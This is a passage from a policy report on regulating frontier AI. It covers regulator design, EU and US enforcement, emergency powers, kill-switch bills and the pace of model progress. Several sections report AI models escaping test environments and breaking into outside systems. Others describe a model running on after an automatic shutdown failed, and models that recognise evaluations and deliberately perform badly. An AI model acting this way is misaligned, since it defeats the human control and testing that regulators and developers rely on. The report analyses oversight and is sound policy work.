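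The evaluator should also follow every firm for two or three years after the sandbox ends, including those that drop out or close. If the sandbox waives a rule, firms that were not admitted may be unable to sell their products. The evaluator would then have to compare the admitted firms' customers with people who used an existing service or got no help.

A single sandbox is usually too small for such a study. Suppose 20 per cent of the products in the comparison group have a serious failure within two years, and the sandbox halves that to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about this many products:

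7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)^2 = 196

That would take 17 sandboxes the size of Spain's. The European Commission could make this possible by asking national authorities to use the same lottery and measure the same outcomes, and then combining their results. A study that measured error rates on thousands of test cases might need fewer products, because it would not have to wait for rare failures.

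Frontier AI has too few developers for either approach, but a government could test whether the sandbox's supervisors notice problems. In the agent trial described earlier, an independent team could secretly plant ten faults in a copy of the agent before it entered the isolated test environment, such as a tendency to use saved passwords without permission. If the supervisors found only three, the government would know not to rely on a report of no faults. If they found all ten, it would have some reason to trust them to find similar faults, though not kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

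## Who should regulate, and with what powers

A supervisor who finds a fault in a model needs the legal power to make the developer fix it, or a way to refer the fault to someone who has that power. The EU has given this power to the European Commission. The United States has not decided who should hold it, and bills and policy proposals published in 2026 would give it to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, private verifiers or some mixture of them.

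### Five kinds of regulator

The table gives a rough judgement of the main options for the United States.

| Regulator | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Keeping secrets | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing civilian agency | Some | Weak against the president | Quick to start | Fair | Good: courts and Congress can question it |
| New commission | None at first | Potentially strong | Slow to start | Has to build secure facilities | Good |
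| Security agency | Strong on hacking, uneven elsewhere | Strong against companies, weak against the president | Quick | Very good | Poor: much of its evidence is classified |
| Industry body under state supervision | Strong | Weak against companies | Quick | Good, if rivals trust it | Depends on the supervisor |
| Competing private regulators | Potentially strong | Depends on who pays them | Quick to change methods | More organisations hold the secrets | Depends on the government's power to revoke licences |

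The Commerce Department could start regulating soonest because it already has CAISI, whose staff test models. But the department also promotes American business, and the president can fire its head at will. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Even if the inquiry finds nothing, a developer whose model Commerce had blocked could raise similar suspicions about that decision.

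Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new commission could take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it inherited staff from other agencies. Fixed terms may also protect commissioners less than they once did. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without accusing them of misconduct.

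The National Security Agency can test a model's hacking ability better than any civilian body and can keep the results secret. But it also spies on foreign computers, sometimes by using software flaws that nobody else knows about. It would have mixed motives when judging a model that finds such flaws, and outsiders could not tell which motive had shaped its judgment.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. The utilities knew that one more accident could turn the public against all of them. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism became much more effective after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators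 had been sleeping on duty. AI developers have more reason than those utilities to hide their methods from one another's engineers, because they compete for the same customers, while the utilities mostly served separate regions.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed competing private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide the outcome and license private organisations to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that failed to achieve the outcome would lose their licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model, argues that the model can keep up with the science because no law fixes the testing method.

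The difficulty is that the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Suppose a careful private regulator keeps the risk of one at 1 in 1,000 a year for each developer, while a careless one lets it reach 1 in 100. Each oversees five developers for five years. The chances that they have a clean record are:

Careful: 0.999^25 = 0.98

Careless: 0.99^25 = 0.78

The careless regulator would therefore look perfect more than three-quarters of the time. The government could learn more from near misses, such as models that leave their test environments, but only if developers report them. If they don't, the government has to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

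Competition can also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

These jobs can be split among several bodies. Security agencies could run the classified tests, and private verifiers could read the logs. A civilian regulator is the best choice for setting the standards and deciding whether to withdraw a model, because it has to give public reasons for its decisions.

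### The EU AI Office's first months

The EU put its regulator inside an existing institution, the Commission, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer does not need its permission to release a model, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. After that, the Commission can take increasingly forceful steps:

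- It can demand documents and other information, under Article 91 of the AI Act.
- It can evaluate the model itself, under Article 92, if the information is inadequate.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million.

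A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether they keep to it. Signing does not give them immunity, but the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

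Within a month, the Office had used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

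The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, restriction or fine for any model developer by early December. It may not be ready for a thorough evaluation, because it was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

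The Office is more open than the informal American review because companies can read the law and challenge the Office's decisions in the EU's courts. It also has tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But it is not independent of politics, because the commissioners who would approve a large fine on an American developer also have to deal with Washington on trade and defence. Its power to withdraw a model can keep the model off the European market, but cannot physically stop an American company from training it or using it internally in Texas.

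Britain has built up expertise without comparable powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute therefore tests models before release only when developers agree to give it access.

### Three plans for an American regulator

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out a stricter plan.

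| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | CAISI, made permanent by law | One or more federal agencies |
| Who sets standards | The under secretary sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Congress sets the main duties; CAISI develops testing standards | The regulator, which can never lower the level of safety required |
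| Who checks | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | CAISI before release, plus outside auditors and assessors | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
| Who can stop a release | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Nobody | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| State laws | Blocks new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state laws on frontier safety | States can be stricter |

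OpenAI proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. It could also release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, even if CAISI lacked the staff or computers to finish on time. Unlike the current American review, this would make any warning public, but the developer, which has the most to gain from a release, would still make the final decision.

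The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would disqualify a less useful one, and the public might not agree with that trade-off.

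The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes one of the main reasons for verifiers to be careful. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners do the same work, then reduce it once the public depends on private verifiers.

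ARI wants the government to do all the examining at first, as Federal Reserve staff do when they continuously supervise the largest banks. Private examiners could join only after officials certified that enough competent ones existed. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

None of these plans is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

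### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a halt to the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could also cover later models trained largely on that model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

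The secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last no more than 45 days. While it was still in force, the secretary could issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until a final order replaced it, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If this law had been in force in June 2026, a provisional order as long as Anthropic's 18-day suspension could have ended before courts could review it on any other grounds.

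But Anthropic would have gained a written explanation and access to the information behind the order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by arguing that the danger was less than catastrophic, so they would have more freedom to act against smaller dangers than larger ones.

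ARI's version would involve a judge much sooner. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's draft bill goes further by requiring a judge to order the suspension in the first place. ARI's plan is a better balance when a model is already attacking other computers, because three days is enough time to contain it while limiting the damage from a mistaken or political order.

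The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to build and maintain ways to limit users, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or shut a model down. The secretary could order them to use these controls if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or its unintended actions killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

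The bill covers only systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at cloud-computing prices, and only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An experimental model has no customers or revenue, so unless officials treated the model as part of an existing product, the bill would miss a case like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the bill's sponsors had in mind. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop an intrusion, and fears that companies would do only the minimum the government required.

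A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave AI companies in control of the kill switch. In September he asked the Senate to pass it without a full debate, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the subject instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### What the US Constitution allows

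A US president cannot create a general licensing system alone, because Congress makes the laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Whether to require every frontier developer to get a licence is probably such a question, so an agency should not rely on an old law about exports or consumer fraud. A new law would be easier to defend in court if it named the regulator, the models covered and the standard for refusing a licence.

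Congress can also use private organisations, as long as a public body stays in charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules of FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had a chance to review the expulsion. A private AI regulator that could block a model by itself would invite a similar challenge. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk because its verifiers can only refer a dangerous model to the secretary.

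**Free speech.** American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld a ban on posting a program for copying DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

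A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could rely on Bernstein's case. The government would reply that programmers read source code to learn from it, but nobody reads billions of weights for their message. The government would have a stronger case for licensing models based on their dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, than on the opinions they express. An American court would almost certainly strike down a copy of China's test of models' political answers.

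If a court treated a licence for AI as a restriction on speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of going to court on the censor. ARI's 72-hour rule comes close to meeting these requirements, but the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders do not.

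**Due process.** Before the government takes something valuable from a company, it usually has to give the company notice and a chance to respond. In an emergency, as when inspectors seize rotten food, it can act first if a fair hearing follows. Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. An appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. By the same reasoning, a regulator that refused a licence because of results on a classified benchmark might not have to reveal the questions, but would need to tell the developer enough to reply.

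**Judicial review.** Judges who review an agency's decision mainly ask whether it followed the law and gave sensible reasons based on the evidence, and they do not repeat the safety tests. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress failed to define "frontier model" or "imminent", judges would have to decide what the term meant, perhaps years after the model at issue was obsolete.

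### Capture and the protection of incumbents

Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If a yearly safety assessment cost $20 million, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40 per cent at a start-up with sales of $50 million. European privacy law offers some evidence of this effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and that the suppliers' market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

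Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made this kind of objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver to let rivals discuss safety. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He said they want barriers that protect them from competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also accused the large developers of trying to shape the rules to suit themselves.

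Ferguson is right to worry about an antitrust exemption, because companies that may legally agree to slow down could also agree on who gets to sell what. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and several experts said antitrust law already lets companies share information about cybersecurity. If the whole industry has to slow down, a law that binds every developer would be safer for competition than a private agreement, because legislators would have to set its limits in public.

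His suspicion is less convincing as an argument against all regulation. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers only for its top tier of developers, so its most expensive duty would fall on incumbents. But size thresholds work less well for a licence, because a small developer's model could also be dangerous. A regulator could instead charge small applicants lower fees or do some of the testing for them.

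Regulators can also guard against capture by incumbents by publishing their tests, deadlines and reasons. A small company can then prepare without hiring a lobbyist, and outsiders can see whether a powerful rival got easier treatment. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final emergency orders, with sensitive details removed. Publication would not prevent capture if the incumbents had written the criteria, so the regulator also needs advice from people who do not work for them.

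ARI would make developers pay private examiners through a fund that the regulator controls. It would also limit how much of an examiner's revenue could come from one developer. The limit would have to be high, because with only five developers to examine, even a firm that worked equally for all of them would get 20 per cent of its AI revenue from each.

Staff moves between regulators and companies are harder to control. In 2002 the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there, and investigators later found that he had been lenient about its failure to prevent money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 by making senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they had recently examined. ARI wants to restrict such moves by AI examiners too.

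OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, proposes temporary tours of duty in government for AI researchers and engineers. The two ideas can be combined if engineers on loan build tests but take no part in decisions about their past or likely future employers. An examiner who makes such decisions should have to wait at least a year before joining a company she examined, and the government should pay her during the wait. Without that pay, many of the best candidates would refuse the job, because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

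## Whether regulators can keep pace with developers

Whoever has the power to stop a model needs to understand it while people are still using it. This is hard because models change faster than the rules for them, which is known as the pacing problem.

### How far models move in the meantime

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and national sandboxes are due 36 months later, in August 2027. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete is a rough measure of how much they change in that time. METR, a non-profit that tests models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length of task that a model can finish half of the time. On METR's figures, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time is about four months in more recent estimates, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute.

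Growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

Doubling every four months: 2^(36/4) = 2^9 = 512

Doubling every seven months: 2^(36/7) = 35

If the best model of August 2024 could complete a ten-minute task, the best model of August 2027 would be able to complete a task of about six hours at the slower rate, or 85 hours (more than two weeks' work) at the faster rate.

The wait for oversight of frontier models is shorter than the sandbox deadline, because the Commission's powers over their developers began in August 2026. But even in 24 months, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow 64-fold at the faster rate and about 11-fold at the slower. The Super Intelligence Force's review takes 120 days, which is about one doubling at the faster rate, so by the time it reports, the newest models might handle tasks twice as long as the models it first studied could.

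The length of the tasks a model can finish does not measure how dangerous it is. METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score, and a model that finishes a two-week programming job is not 512 times as dangerous as one that finishes a ten-minute job. A single good answer about a pathogen might do more harm than either job. The recent measurements are also unreliable. METR warns that its current tasks cannot properly measure anything above 16 hours, and the strongest models of 2026 have reached that limit. The 512-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody can yet check whether the trend behind it has continued.

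Governments sometimes act much faster than these dates suggest. The Commerce Department suspended Fable three days after its release. The order was quick to write, but officials take much longer to learn what models can do, agree on rules and hire people who can apply them.

### Learning what a new model can do

A government with access to a model can learn a good deal about it before the public sees it. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. But tests can miss abilities, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that some frontier models recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do badly.

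Britain's institute seems to find more vulnerabilities than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

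Testers' findings also have to reach the people who make decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government suspended it. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle between officials and business leaders close to the president. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so other governments and outside scientists cannot build on it or correct it.

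### Writing the rules

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the Commission's first enforcement powers over those models began more than five years after the proposal.

Amending the law is quicker but still slow compared with AI development. Negotiators spent six months on the changes they agreed in May 2026, which took effect at the end of July. According to Jordamøn, the high-risk duties were postponed partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

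Some of the delay occurs because governments have not decided whether to act, which faster procedures would not fix. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten their rules, because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

### Building a staff

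The table compares the three main government bodies that test frontier models.

| | EU AI Office | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | €46.5 million, by a 2025 count | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year, inferred from comparisons with CAISI |
| Staff | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | Less than a third of Britain's total | More than three times CAISI's total |
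| Pay | Fixed EU scales | Federal scales, mostly below $200,000 | Technical jobs advertised at up to about £145,000 in 2025 |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary |
| Power to act on a bad result | The Commission can order changes or a withdrawal | None | None |

The EU has the strongest powers but few people to use them. About 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office work in its safety unit, according to a reply from technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Other counts are slightly lower, such as the 36 people reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but later counts still put the unit at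 about 40, so that figure may describe the existing team. In May 2026, about 18 models worldwide exceeded the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, which leaves the unit roughly two people per model. The same staff also have to assess companies' safety frameworks and investigate incidents.

The EU needs more than 150 people for the work, but hiring has been slow, partly because its rigid pay scales cannot compete with AI companies' salaries, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (tportal). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). At the faster rate, task length would double about ten times by 2030.

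National authorities, which supervise most AI products but not frontier models, are further behind. Member states had to designate them by August 2025, but only nine of the 27 had fully done so by June 2026, according to *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations* (Callahan, 2026), which gives no source for the count.

CAISI has a more basic problem, which is a lack of money. Its regular budget of about $10 million would buy only about 330 leading AI chips if each cost $30,000, with nothing left for salaries. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill would give the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte,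 thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

CAISI has also had unstable leadership, which more money would not fix. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. By November the government had renamed the centre CAISSI (the last two letters stand for "super intelligence") and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Supporters hope the change will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear the White House will suppress findings the industry dislikes.

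Britain's institute shows that a government can hire good testers if it relaxes its usual procedures. Its founders kept it free of much of the civil service's bureaucracy, and at least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But the institute cannot require developers to give it access, and in September 2026 Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a first for a major model.

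### When review at release comes too late

The break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models all happened during tests, so a review shortly before launch can come too late to prevent them. By the end of September 2026, Google had also confirmed that models had escaped from its test environments. One OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but the public learned of it only when the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September. In another incident that month, an automatic shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate.

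The EU's AI Act fits such cases poorly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, but covers tests in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a test it meant to isolate was never a real-world test, even if the model got into another company's computers. Mehta notes that the Act places some duties on developers of the most capable models during development, but that tools a company never plans to sell remain largely outside formal regulation.

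A review at release cannot fill these gaps, so officials also need rules that apply inside the company, and information about its work, while it is still developing the model.

### Principles first, detailed rules later

Salvador's licensing proposal would start with broad principles and move towards exact rules as the regulator learned, but the same approach could work without a licence. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, contrasts a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must follow a named testing protocol. The paper recommends that governments start with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, urgently build their own expertise, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves.

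The 2026 incidents illustrate the advantage of a broad principle over a detailed rule. A principle that models under test must not reach outside systems would cover every escape, whatever its cause. A rule that listed particular network settings would miss any cause its drafters had not foreseen, so a company could comply fully and still have an accident.

The drawback of starting with principles is that officials have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. An inspector can enforce a detailed rule with a checklist, but enforcing a principle takes an official who knows enough to argue with the company's engineers. Regulators therefore need the most expertise at the beginning, when they have the least.

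Until the regulator catches up, developers will largely decide what the principles mean. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies already make important judgements about what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For example, a company might have to record that it stopped trying to break its safeguards after 300 hours, and why. Officials could then compare companies and turn the best practice into a rule.

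### Delegated updates and expiry dates

Legislators can also write the purpose of a rule into law and let a regulator update the details. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute thresholds in this way. The Parliament and member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This process can therefore take longer than one doubling at the faster rate, but it is much quicker than passing a new law.

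Updating rules regularly requires evidence. Under the AI Act, national authorities must publish lessons from their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. Mehta suggests reviewing, at least once a year, the form that developers use to report dangers, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. Regular updates also mean that elected legislators lose some control over details that can matter a great deal, such as which companies the law covers.

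An expiry date forces legislatures to review a law. It also protects against abuse, because a government that inherits a powerful reporting system has to persuade the legislature to keep it. But legislatures can also let useful laws lapse. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the US programme that checked whether high-risk chemical plants were protected against terrorists, so inspectors lost their authority although the danger had not changed. It would be safer to set short expiry dates for particular tests and thresholds, which become outdated quickly, and much longer ones for the regulator's basic power to inspect.

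### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Such evaluators could watch tests as they happened, see models that only staff use and ask an engineer about a strange result the same day, without needing a new rule for each model.

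Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take up about three-quarters of the AI Office's safety unit. Like outside auditors, the evaluators would need a legal right of access, because developers can otherwise withhold models, as Amodei's company did from Britain's institute in the same month he made his proposal. They would also need a way to make somebody act on what they find.

Regulators who work inside a company for years may start to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of banks. Staff told him that some on-site examiners had come to defer to the banks they supervised. Regularly rotating evaluators between AI laboratories would help, but they would need months to learn how each new laboratory works.

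Competitors could do some of the testing instead. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it would not address escapes during testing before release.

### Incident reports and early warnings

Incident reporting costs less than embedded evaluators because companies do most of the work. The EU's code of practice gives signatories two to 15 days to make a first report on a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. Mehta proposes that developers also report dangers that have not yet caused harm, including worrying abilities, signs that a model is avoiding oversight, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's training.

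Regulators could struggle with the volume of incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for a team of 40. Companies should therefore report serious cases at once and summarise the rest.

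Mehta proposes agreeing in advance on how to respond to reports, so that officials would not have to negotiate measures during an emergency. A government coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have measures planned, such as isolating a network or withdrawing staff access to a model.

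The scheme borrows from Basel III, the international rules under which banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. In Mehta's version, a developer whose model could do more damage would need stronger controls. One of his measures is:

Effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 would score 1 × 10^25. If the developer connected the model to many more internal systems and its reach rose to 0.4, the score would quadruple without further training, and the developer would have to tighten the model's controls.

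A perfectly isolated model would score zero because its reach is zero, but OpenAI's model was supposed to be isolated before it broke into Hugging Face. Mehta recognises this danger and would set a minimum value of R for highly capable models. The scale is also relative, so if every developer gave its agents twice as much freedom, their values of A would stay the same. The measure is intended to reveal risks building up across the industry, but it would not show this one.

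The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same jailbreak working on models from two developers. A dangerous result on an agreed test would tighten controls immediately. False alarms are a real cost of such triggers. If five developers each ran four tests a month, and 2 per cent of the tests gave a false alarm, the number of false alarms a year would be:

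5 × 4 × 12 × 0.02 = 4.8

The automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring or a short pause in one project, and a person should decide on anything more drastic.

Nobody has tested the proposal. Mehta acknowledges that its measures are estimates derived from other estimates and could give false assurance. Bank supervisors can check a balance sheet and watch market prices, and a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but AI has no equivalent of these. Regulators could still prepare responses in advance without the formula, and could rehearse them with developers before any law required it.

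### The case against speed

One danger of making rules quickly is that an emergency measure can outlast the emergency, because nobody wants to be blamed for removing it. In 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, governments restricted the liquids passengers could carry. Many airports still enforced the 100-millilitre limit almost two decades later. A hasty rule for AI could last just as long, especially if it protected large companies from smaller rivals.

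Companies also find it hard to invest when the rules keep changing. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and a developer may hesitate to start an expensive training run if the requirements could change before the model is ready. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the AI Act's constant experimentation and learning make it less stable than people believe. Postponing the high-risk duties added to this instability. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored the deadline gained 16 months, so firms may take the next deadline less seriously.

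These are good reasons to make changes predictable, but not to avoid making them. Central banks change interest rates several times a year, and businesses cope partly because they know the meeting dates and can read the reasons for each decision. An AI regulator could likewise update its tests on a fixed date each year, explain each change and exempt training runs already under way unless it found an urgent danger.

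The objection is strongest against permanent duties, such as a rule on who may train a frontier model, because companies will build their businesses around them. It is much weaker against an order to disconnect a model that is attacking someone else's computers, because officials can lift the order the next day if they were wrong. Collingridge recommended reversible decisions of this kind.
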